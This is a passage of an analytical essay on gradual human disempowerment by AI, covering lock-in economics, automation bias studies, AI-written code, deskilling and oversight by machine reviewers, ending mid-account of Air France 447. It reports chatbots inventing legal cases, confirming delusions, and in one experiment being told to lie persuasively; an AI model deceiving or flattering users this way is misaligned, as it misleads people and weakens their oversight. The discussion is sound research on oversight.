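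*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that people can misjudge what a machine does for them. The researchers studied 1.5 million consumer conversations held between 12 and 19 December 2025 with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. One AI model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. In a test, more than 95 percent of the stronger model's grades were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard for such a short scale.

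The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or take over actions that ought to express the user's own values. For example, some users asked the chatbot to write out romantic messages, sent them almost unchanged and came back for the next one. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, in which the chatbot confirmed delusions or made things up, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1 percent of those about software.

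Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. They found users who had acted on false beliefs and users who regretted sending a message the AI had written. A typical phrase from the second group was "it wasn't me". Distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 percent. Both figures are probably too low, since few people return to a chatbot to report a regret.

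The most important finding for step 1 is that, in a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to those with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers don't know why, and the mix of people who send ratings may have changed. If people particularly like conversations in which they give up their own judgement, their approval is a poor test of whether the machine decides better.

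The study provides less evidence about dependence. The researchers deliberately left out lost skills that don't affect a person's beliefs or values, such as navigating by the stars after the arrival of GPS. They graded reliance separately and found that in more than one conversation in 10,000, the user seemed unable to function without AI. But they saw only single conversations, so they could not tell whether these users had managed well a year earlier.

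### Competitors who hand over more

A firm may hand over decisions that its managers would rather keep. Suppose a freight company earns 5 pence on each pound of sales, and a rival lets software plan its routes and cuts its prices by 6 percent. The company would lose money by matching those prices, so it must find a similar saving or lose its customers. It may therefore adopt similar software even if this doesn't help drivers, improve road safety or preserve anyone's ability to work without it.

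In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect this pressure to spread from routine work to investment, hiring and the choice of suppliers. A firm that insisted on close human oversight would be slower than one that gave it up. Machines are also easier to scale, because a person needs years of training, while anyone with enough computing power can copy a program. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people, but face few comparable costs for AI.

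Expecting machines to take over decisions can make the handover happen sooner. Kulveit and colleagues call it *anticipatory disinvestment* when people stop investing in a human skill because they expect machines to replace it. If medical students avoid radiology because they expect AI to read the scans, hospitals will run short of radiologists and need the AI sooner, so the prediction will come true partly because people believed it.

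Competition doesn't always reward the firm that hands over the most decisions, though, because customers and courts also punish mistakes. The St. Louis Fed found that 16.8 percent of medical secretaries used AI, while a common method that predicts use from job content gave 61 percent. It also found less use than predicted in prescribing treatments and checking documents for compliance, where privacy rules and the consequences of errors matter a great deal. If the law makes every firm keep a person in charge of some decision, being careful about it doesn't put a firm at a disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect competitive pressure, but they don't measure how many firms adopt AI because of it.

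### How early choices commit later ones

Even a person with no competitors may find it impractical to refuse a machine once others have arranged their lives around it, as Kaczynski argued about the car. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur worked out how this can happen when everyone chooses sensibly. He imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone joins it, whether or not it is the better side. Paying a few drivers a little to switch would then not change which side people use.

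*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models people who arrive one at a time to replace worn-out equipment. They can't wait, so each picks whichever technology is worth more to them that day. The technologies have *increasing returns*, meaning that each adoption makes a technology more valuable to the next person who chooses it. This may happen because its makers learn from experience or because more people know how to use it. Arthur concluded that an economy can become locked in to an inferior technology that ordinary taxes and subsidies won't easily dislodge.

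The historian of technology standards Puffert, in *Path dependence*, reproduces an example with numbers. To fit it to decisions, imagine 100 hospitals choosing software to allocate beds. Program A works well immediately, but nobody can see how it decides. Program B shows its reasons, so staff can check them and take over if necessary, but it is awkward until many hospitals have helped to improve it. If a hospitals have already chosen A and b hospitals have chosen B, the next hospital gets

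A: 10 + 0.1a  B: 4 + 0.3b.

| Earlier adoptions of the same program | 0 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A to the next hospital | 10 | 13 | 16 | 20 |
| Value of B to the next hospital | 4 | 13 | 22 | 34 |

The first hospital compares 10 with 4 and chooses A. The second compares 10.1 with 4, and by the hundredth the comparison is 19.9 with 4, because nobody has chosen B and so it has never improved. All choose A, and together they get 1,495. If all of them had chosen B, they would have got 1,885, although the first 30 would have done worse than with A. If the makers also send their improvements to existing customers, as software companies usually do, every hospital gets about 20 with A instead of about 34 with B.

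The cost of changing course also rises as more hospitals choose A. A government that wanted hospitals to use B would have to pay each new customer enough to offset B's disadvantage, until hospitals chose B without a subsidy. If it started before any hospital had chosen, it would pay the first 20 hospitals a total of 63. If it started after 100 hospitals had chosen A, it would pay the next 54 about 435, nearly seven times as much, and the first 100 would still be using A.

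The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that people can look ahead and coordinate. For example, the owner of B could sell it below cost at first and raise the price once it had become the better program. They also doubted that anyone had found a real case of such an avoidable mistake. In the studies they cite, the Dvorak keyboard has an advantage of at most 2 to 6 percent over the QWERTY keyboard, the usual example. Puffert answers that foresight is often poor when a technology is new. Arthur adds that expectations can make matters worse, since buyers who think A will win have another reason to buy it.

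The objection is a good one when the owner of the better product can charge for what makes it better. It is weaker when the advantage is being able to do without a machine, because much of that benefit goes to patients and to other hospitals in an emergency, and they don't buy the software. A seller who cut the price of B to win customers might therefore never recover the money, even if everyone foresaw that B would be better for the public.

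### Systems that need people less

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these pressures also act on whole societies. In their account, economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees it. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and indirectly, because the systems need human labour and thought. If machines supply the labour and thought, people lose some of both kinds of influence. Machines may also pursue whatever harmful aims the systems already reward, and do so more efficiently. Because the systems depend on one another, problems in one worsen problems in the others. If people lose enough influence, they will no longer control enough resources to protect themselves, and perhaps not enough to survive.

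Wages account for about 60 percent of American output and consumer spending for about 70 percent. People without wages buy less, so firms have less reason to make what those people want. In culture, an idea that ruins its believers has usually died out with them, but machines could keep spreading it. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given even harsh rulers a reason to educate their subjects and share some power with them.

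The three systems can reinforce one another. Companies that replace workers with AI grow richer and can spend more on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. The resulting laws and attitudes make it easier to replace more workers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies needs its citizens' consent less, and AI gives it better ways to influence what they believe. Citizens who want the state to protect their jobs would be asking a government that no longer needs their work, and they would find it harder to organise.

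Kaczynski wrote about people's dependence on machines, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with institutions that no longer need people. The two changes can happen together. Workers can stop a railway or a ministry by going on strike, even if they have no legal right to run it. People seldom think of strikes as an off switch, but they are one, and it stops working if machines do the work instead.

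The paper relies mostly on historical evidence, which is more mixed than its argument suggests. Oil-rich states are a rough test, because they too can raise money without taxing wages. Several Gulf monarchies rely on oil revenue and give their citizens little say, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions that people build beforehand may therefore survive when a government no longer depends on their labour. But Norway still needs people to staff its offices and army, so it tests only part of the claim.

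In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. One is that society comes to depend on AI, so the immediate downsides of restraint become more obvious than the dangers it would prevent. He rates this as difficult to reverse, but less so than advances in training methods and the release of dangerous models, which he rates as almost impossible to reverse. He would let people keep using existing systems that are not themselves catastrophically dangerous while governments stopped the training of more powerful ones. This would reduce those downsides, but it would not make anyone less dependent on the systems they already had.

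### Decisions that people took back

People have sometimes reversed a handover quickly. In 2020 the pandemic forced England to cancel its school-leaving exams, so the exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to predict each student's grades and rank the students in each subject. An algorithm then adjusted the grades, largely to fit each school's past results. It lowered nearly two-fifths of the teachers' A-level grades. Students received their results on 13 August and protested. Four days later the government abandoned the algorithm and gave students the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's.

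The reversal was possible because the teachers' grades were already in a database, and because students could see exactly what they had lost because of the algorithm. The algorithm affected hundreds of thousands of students, but no organisation had spent years arranging its work around it. The reversal still had drawbacks. The share of A-level entries that received one of the top two grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to 38 percent, and universities suddenly had to find room for many more students who had met their offers.

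The harm was much harder to see in the Netherlands, where the government used a system called SyRI to combine data about people's work, benefits, taxes and housing. SyRI marked some people as possible fraudsters for officials to investigate, usually without those people knowing. Civil rights groups and a trade union federation sued, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The government stopped using it. Officials had run SyRI in only a handful of projects and could still investigate fraud in other ways, so the ruling did not interrupt benefit payments.

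Governments can also keep a decision from machines in the first place. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had to give anything up or promise inspections. The statement matters for competition because each side might otherwise fear that the other would gain an advantage by responding faster. But both can still let AI interpret the warnings a president would act on, perhaps with only minutes to decide. Barnett cites the START treaties as a stronger precedent, because Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear forces despite deep distrust.

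These cases show that people can reverse or refuse a handover, but they are favourable ones. General-purpose AI already has far more users, and they use it for many unrelated tasks, which makes a complete withdrawal harder. People can still stop using it for one task at a time. A school can stop using AI to mark essays and go on using it to plan timetables. An organisation can also drop one supplier, as the Pentagon set out to do with Claude in 2026, and still depend on AI in general.

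Most office work can still be done without AI. The St. Louis Fed found that at least 30 percent of the people doing each task it surveyed did not use AI for it. This is the best current evidence against the idea that Americans already depend on AI too much at work to go back. It doesn't prove that all AI users could go back, because the survey did not cover how well they would manage without it, and the people who don't use AI may work for different employers.

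General-purpose AI meets the condition of visible harm least well. An English student could compare the algorithm's grade with the teacher's, but a chatbot user has no second version of the conversation to check against. Sharma and colleagues also found that users often liked the conversations that worried the researchers most. Courts can sometimes act on harm that the victims can't see. The Dutch court objected to SyRI partly because the state would not disclose how the system chose people to investigate. But the developers of a large AI model might disclose everything they have and still be unable to explain why it made a particular decision.

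## When decisions become too complex for people to check

Step 2 of the argument requires that people can neither make the decisions nor check them, but checking a decision is often far easier than making it. Whether people can still check a decision depends on why they can't make it themselves, and a decision can be "too complex" in at least four ways.

### Too fast, too many, too opaque or too hard

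Some decisions happen too fast for people to step in, but people can still understand and check how they are made. A car's airbag controller has a few hundredths of a second after a crash begins to decide whether to fire the airbag, so no driver could approve the decision. Engineers write the rule beforehand, test it by crashing cars, and can read the controller's record after a real accident.

Some decisions are too numerous for people to check one by one. Visa's network carries more than 200 billion card payments a year, and software looks for signs of fraud while the customer waits at the till. A clerk could check almost any one payment by phoning the cardholder, but at a minute each, checking them all would take nearly two million full-time clerks. Banks can instead check a random sample to find out how often the software is wrong, but most customers whose cards it wrongly blocks still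 have to complain themselves.

A decision can also be too opaque for people to check. YouTube chooses videos for each viewer with neural networks, programs that learn from past behaviour by adjusting huge numbers of internal weights. An engineer can judge whether a recommended video suits the viewer, but nobody can trace the choice back through the weights to a reason that a person would recognise. The company can still test two versions of the system on different groups of viewers to see which keeps people watching longer, but this does not show whether the viewers are glad they kept watching.

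Finally, a decision may be beyond human expertise. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators at first took for a mistake. They could see the whole board, but they didn't know enough to judge the move until AlphaGo won the game.

Extra staff and better records help when decisions are too fast or too numerous for people to check. They help much less with YouTube's choices or AlphaGo's, which people have to judge by results. That judgment depends heavily on how soon the results arrive and whether anyone can interpret them.

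### A proof that nobody will ever read

Mathematics is the field where people are best placed to check results, but even there a proof can be too long to read. In 2016 the computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a supercomputer to settle whether someone could colour every whole number red or blue so that no trio satisfying a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, was all one colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. The proof filled about 200 terabytes, so no person could have found it or will ever read it.

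The program that found the proof was intricate and might have contained errors, but it wrote down its steps in a form that a much simpler program could check. The checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and rejects the whole proof if any step fails. Lean, a widely used system for checking proofs, works in much the same way for mathematics in general. A small program at its core, the kernel, checks every step. People need to trust only the kernel, because a correct kernel would reject a false proof even from a machine far cleverer than any mathematician.

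People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. For a theorem, this may take a page or two of reading. For a decision system, it can be the hardest part. In 2009 researchers in Sydney proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof took about 20 years of combined work, although seL4 has fewer than 10,000 lines of code. AI can greatly reduce the work needed for such proofs, but no proof can show that people chose the right specification. Christiano's police force, which suppressed complaints, would meet a specification that required only a low number of reported crimes.

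A central bank that let a machine set interest rates would have no quick, reliable way to check its decisions. A change in rates takes a year or more to affect prices fully. By then an oil shock may also have moved prices, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the rate had stayed the same. Even if economists could later mark each decision right or wrong, it would take about 200 decisions, by ordinary statistical standards, to distinguish a machine that is right 60 percent of the time from a coin toss. A bank that sets rates eight times a year would need about 25 years to make that many decisions.

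Military plans are even harder to check. Armies never carry out most of them, and when peace follows a plan to deter an attack, the enemy may never have intended to attack. Exercises and war games provide some evidence, but the planners usually write the rules, so the same mistake about the enemy can affect both the plan and the test.

### People as checkers

People may not check a machine's output even when checking is easy. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes lawyers who filed a court brief containing six cases that a chatbot had invented. A search of any legal database would have shown that the cases did not exist. The lawyers' mistake is an example of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own evidence should raise doubt.

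Expertise gives some protection against a machine's wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 percent to 46 percent. A hospital would probably not keep a system that was wrong so often, but rarer errors might be harder to catch, because radiologists would have more time to grow to trust the system.

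Training people to doubt AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, then a common chatbot model. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73 percent, against 85 percent for the others. About 70 percent of the doctors in both groups chose to consult the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician.

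In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether experience teaches people when to trust an AI. Students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. On the first four, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time or the wrong answer every time. The fifth was the question the student had got right with the most confidence (95 percent on average), and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. Some students saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did. The table gives the share of students who gave up their correct answer on the fifth question.

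| | Chatbot right on the first four | Chatbot wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not see them | 38% | 48% |

Only the students who saw the correct answers learned to distrust the bad chatbot. The others learned nothing useful, and the difference between 38 and 48 percent could be due to chance. The 67 percent is also troubling, because these students had good evidence that the chatbot was reliable, which made them easier to mislead when it was wrong. Jones and colleagues instructed the chatbot to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie, which companies don't normally do with their products. But their main result fits the contrast between proofs and interest rates. People can adjust their trust when they quickly learn who was right, but in many important decisions they find out late or never.

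People may prefer to avoid the effort of answering carefully. *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, by Shaw and Nave, describes experiments in which 1,372 people solved puzzles whose obvious answer is often wrong, while the researchers secretly varied whether a chatbot's advice was right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that in the first experiment, people who opened the chat followed wrong advice about 80 percent of the time. Accuracy was about 46 percent without a chatbot, 71 percent when its advice was right and 31 percent when it was wrong. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes another experiment, in which paying for accuracy helped a little. People with a model that was usually wrong got 9 percent of the questions right, or 16 percent if they were paid for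 accuracy, compared with 27 percent for people without AI.

Some studies find that people defer to AI less readily. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with the general public on an identification task with AI advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, so the doctors were probably not copying it. These results are only partly reassuring, because a cadet who rejects good advice is also a poor checker, and doctors who write their own notes might still miss a serious error in the chatbot's notes.

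### Does a human check help?

A person who checks a machine can do harm as well as good, because she will sometimes overrule it when it is right. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 measured effects from 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. That shortfall was just under a quarter of the typical spread between scores (Hedges' g = −0.23). In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision.

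The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. With fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule the AI.

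This is a problem for anyone who hopes to keep control by having a person approve each decision. According to step 1, people hand over the decisions that machines make better, and those are the ones where a human check lowered the average result. The AI systems in these experiments are now old, but newer ones outperform people at more tasks, so the problem has probably spread. Even so, a checker who lowers average accuracy by rejecting a few good decisions may still be worth having if she also stops one that would have caused a disaster. Experiments with hotel reviews can't measure that benefit.

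Explanations from the AI also made no significant difference in the pooled experiments. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), however, explanations reduce overreliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the task alone. An explanation of a sudoku solution would help because the reader can test it, while a fluent explanation of an interest-rate decision may only make the decision more convincing.

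People may also stop checking a machine's decisions because checking costs more than it saves. If the machine makes an error with probability p, a checker catches a share d of its errors, and each error costs H, then checking saves an average of p·d·H per decision. Suppose a check costs £20 and catches half of the errors, and each error costs £1,000. While the machine is wrong 10 percent of the time, a check saves £50 on average and is well worth doing. Once the machine is wrong only 1 percent of the time, a check saves £5, and a sensible manager drops it. The firm then no longer employs anyone to check the decisions, even though they are no harder to check than before.

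Effort also affects whether people correct a machine's errors. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They corrected fewer of its errors when each correction took extra work. People in this position formally control every label, but they use that control less as it becomes more tedious.

### Code that its owners have not read

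Software is a good example of this, because programmers used to write nearly all of it and could usually find out why a line was there. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that a team at OpenAI began building a product in August 2025 without writing any code themselves. Five months later it had about a million lines, all written by Codex, the company's AI programmer. The team grew from three engineers to seven. At 300 lines an hour, a fairly careful pace, three people reading the code full time would have needed more than six months.

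Engineers on the OpenAI team describe what they want, and AI agents do almost all of the reviewing. People may review a change before it goes in but don't have to. When something fails, the engineers ask what information or tool Codex lacked and have it write the fix. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI used the product, so the method works at that scale. Lopopolo says the team does not know how well such a codebase will stay coherent over years. The team also makes few firm promises to outsiders, and a hospital would need to know more before running its wards on a program built this way.

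People kept a better understanding of the code when Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, was rewritten. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Claude translated its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to another, Rust, in 11 days. Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun. Sumner read a lot of the new code but not all of it. He relied on three safeguards: the new code followed the old almost line by line, so anyone who knew the original could find their way around; two other copies of Claude reviewed every line; and the program had to pass an existing set of tests with more than a million checks.

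The Rust version of Bun passed all the existing tests but later turned out to contain at least 19 new faults. One came from a line that looks almost the same in both languages but always runs in Zig, while Rust leaves it out of the finished program. Sumner's team fixed all 19, and the new version also removed 128 older bugs. By July it appeared to be running on millions of devices, according to Willison (2026). The case shows how far people can trust code they haven't read if they have a good independent test. But Bun's team knew the original program and already had its design and tests, whereas the OpenAI team started with an empty folder and Codex wrote the tests as well as the code.

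Few studies measure how well people understand code that AI wrote for them. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional programmers complete one small task by hand and another with a chatbot. The researchers then planted errors in both programs and in a third that was new to the participants. Participants found 88.5 percent of the errors in the code they wrote by hand, 80 percent in the code they made with the chatbot and 66.9 percent in the unfamiliar code.

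So people who use AI know its code less well than their own, but better than a stranger's. The chatbot saved about ten minutes of programming and added only half a minute to the search for errors. However, each task involved only one short piece of code, and the participants wrote the requests and fitted the answers together themselves. People who supervise dozens of agents do neither for most of the code. Ten participants also said they had checked the chatbot's code only superficially. One had seen the tests pass and left the rest as "a problem for my future self".

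### Nobody ever understood an airliner

These concerns may seem to put too much weight on what any one person understands. A Boeing 747 has about six million parts, and no engineer has ever understood them all. Nobody understands a modern economy either. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices let people act on knowledge that no single mind could hold. When flour becomes more expensive, a baker can use less of it without knowing why the price rose. Institutions cope with complexity by dividing the work, and people routinely rely on things they don't fully understand, such as lifts.

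The objection is right that no single person has to understand everything. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026), a review of 76 accounts by software practitioners, makes the same point about teams. A gap in one programmer's knowledge does little harm if a colleague can fill it, but it becomes a problem when nobody can. Some engineer understood each part of a traditional airliner, so an investigator who kept asking would eventually find someone who could answer. When an AI system has designed a part and nobody has studied it, the investigator may find only a machine to question, or an engineer who knows only that the part passed its tests.

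Division of labour can fail even when each part has its expert. Boeing gave a flight-control program on the 737 Max more power to push the nose down, and some of the people responsible for assessing its safety did not know. The program contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. But because engineers understood the program, investigators could establish what it had done, and Boeing could change it. Forster's Machine, in which every part has an attendant but nobody understands the whole, illustrates the danger of dividing knowledge among experts, though it doesn't cover the case where no attendant understands some of the parts.

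There also wasn't always someone who understood each part. In 1976, Weizenbaum was already writing about programs that nobody understood, and surgeons have used general anaesthetics since 1846 although scientists still can't fully explain how they work. Anaesthetics are a serious problem for the reply, because patients have benefited greatly from them. Doctors can manage without an explanation because they see within minutes whether a patient is asleep and can compare the results of thousands of similar operations. So people can safely depend on something that nobody understands if they can test it well. They are in difficulty only when they can neither understand a decision nor test its results well, as would happen with a machine that set interest rates for reasons no economist could follow.

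### Letting machines do the checking

If people can't check a machine's decisions, another machine might be able to. This is already normal practice in software. When copies of Claude reviewed the new version of Bun, they saw only the changes, not the reasoning of the copy that had made them, and were told to assume the code was wrong. One found code that would have released the same block of memory twice, an error that can crash a program. The code had looked plausible and had already passed the compiler's checks.

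A second machine helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of errors, and their misses are unrelated, only 1 percent get past both. But if half of the errors the first reviewer misses are of a kind neither can detect, the second catches 90 percent of the other half, and 5.5 percent of all errors get through. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot could never bring this below 5 percent. Copies of one model learned from the same data, so they are likely to share some blind spots, although nobody has a reliable figure for how many.

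The kernel in a proof checker avoids this difficulty because it is small enough for people to inspect, but an AI reviewer is as hard to understand as the system it reviews. People can still use it well if they ask it for findings they can check. If it reports a specific error, such as memory that a program releases twice, it helps a programmer check the code, because she can follow the report and confirm it. If it reports that a million lines contain no errors, she has nothing specific to confirm and must rely on its judgment in place of her own.

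When people can't confirm the reports themselves, AI checkers may make the decisions safer but deepen the dependence. A developer in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) says that when his colleagues find a bug in code they can't understand, they give it to an AI, ask for a fix, and run the tests again. The program keeps working, but nobody on the team learns how it works. They now need one AI to write the code and another to check it. If the same company supplies both, a single outage would leave them unable to repair or check the program.

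## How people lose the skill to take over

In step 3 of the argument, people lose the means to take over from a machine. The most studied cause is *deskilling*, in which people lose a skill because they no longer practice it after a machine takes over the task.

### The work that automation leaves behind

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why automation tends to make the people it leaves in charge less capable. She wrote mainly about industrial plants where a computer runs the process and an operator watches. Designers often regard the operator as unreliable and try to do without him. But they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify, so the operator is left with the rest. He has to watch the system and take over when it fails.

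To take over from a machine, an operator needs skills he no longer uses. An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly to a new level with few adjustments. A beginner overshoots, then corrects too far, and the plant swings back and forth. After a few years of only watching, an expert may perform like a beginner again and will find it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from his own last adjustment. He also needs more skill than on an ordinary day, because he usually takes over when something has already gone wrong.

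An operator's knowledge fades too, because people easily recall only what they often use. The operator also lacks an up-to-date understanding of the plant's state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must act immediately can't do this. *Takeover time* is how long the fallback needs before it can do the work, and even a highly skilled operator needs some.

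Watching an automated process is also hard. Experiments on attention have found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can no longer keep their attention on a display where very little happens. Managers sometimes make operators keep a written log, but people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators switched the process to manual. She thought workers valued the skill of manual control partly because it assured them that they could take over.

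Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. This connects step 1 to step 3, since a machine that decides well gives people less practice at deciding. But she reasoned from studies of how operators work and did not measure loss of skill.

### What airline pilots forget

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had flown an average of 17,844 hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. They flew several phases of a flight with different amounts of automation, while a copilot working with the researchers followed the pilots' orders but gave no advice.

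The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound. They rarely strayed off course, although only two of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that tells pilots how to steer) switched off. During arrivals, they missed an assigned altitude by more than 300 feet once in 48 attempts on autopilot and five times in 48 by hand, a difference that could be due to chance. They did worst at holding their speed after breaking off a landing, when they missed 12 of 32 targets in one of the two hand-flying conditions.

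The pilots' thinking skills had declined more. Without the computer that stores the route and tracks the aircraft's position, which the researchers had taken away, they had to navigate by radio beacons and charts, a skill none of them still practised. Nearly all could tune the radio and reach the beacon, but seven misjudged the point at which to break off the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the published minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no mistakes of this kind.

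Casner and colleagues also blocked the simulated tubes that measure airspeed and disabled the alerts that would have helped the pilots find the fault. All 16 noticed something was wrong, and 15 correctly diagnosed it. But 15 followed the false reading until they set off a warning that the aircraft was close to a *stall*, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. Half of them set it off at least four times, and one did so 13 times. Pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings at their airlines did no better than the rest.

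About every two minutes, a researcher asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their thinking skills if they follow the flight closely while the computer navigates. But carelessness might cause both the daydreaming and the errors, whatever the computer had done to the pilots' skills.

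The researchers tested each pilot only once and had no earlier scores, so they could not show that the pilots' skills had declined. But their results fit a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots and then stopped them flying for four months. The pilots kept most of their hand-eye skill, but their memory for procedures and their ability to recognise faults deteriorated significantly. A pilot who still flies smoothly by hand may therefore seem more prepared to take over than he is.

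### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied Polish doctors at four clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. After introducing it, the clinics used it on some days and not on others. The study compared the doctors' scores in 795 examinations from the three months before the change with their scores in 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after it.

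Before the clinics had AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. After the clinics introduced AI, doctors found one in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they did without it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

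Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics had room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. The later patients were slightly younger and included more men, but the fall remained after adjusting for age and sex. The two clinics with the highest initial rates fell the most, as we would expect if those rates were partly due to luck. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone.

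Another reason for doubt is that the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, in which case some of the fall had nothing to do with skill. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, below the original 28.4 percent, even though randomised trials have found that this kind of AI raises the rate by about eight points. Doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination as before.

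Three months is a short time in which to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, which would be a change of habit more than a loss of ability. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* interprets a study of AI-assisted colonoscopy by Okumura and colleagues as a sign that doctors learn from the AI over time. The Polish result is a good reason to run a randomised trial, but it is weak evidence that AI has made experienced doctors worse.

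### Air France 447

The crash of Air France Flight 447 on 1 June 2009 shows what can happen when automation suddenly returns control to people. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. According to the report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, the captain left for his scheduled rest at about 2:00, shortly before the aircraft entered a stormy region near the equator. The copilot at the controls was 32 and had flown 2,936 hours, and the other was 37 and had flown 6,547. At about 2:10, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed.

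| Time | Aircraft and instruments | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot and then the automatic thrust disconnect. A displayed speed falls from about 275 knots to 60. The automatic protection against stalling is lost. | The younger copilot takes the controls and pulls the nose up. |
| 2:10:16 | The stall warning has sounded briefly twice. The aircraft is climbing. | The older copilot says "we've lost the speeds" and starts reading out messages in no clear order. |
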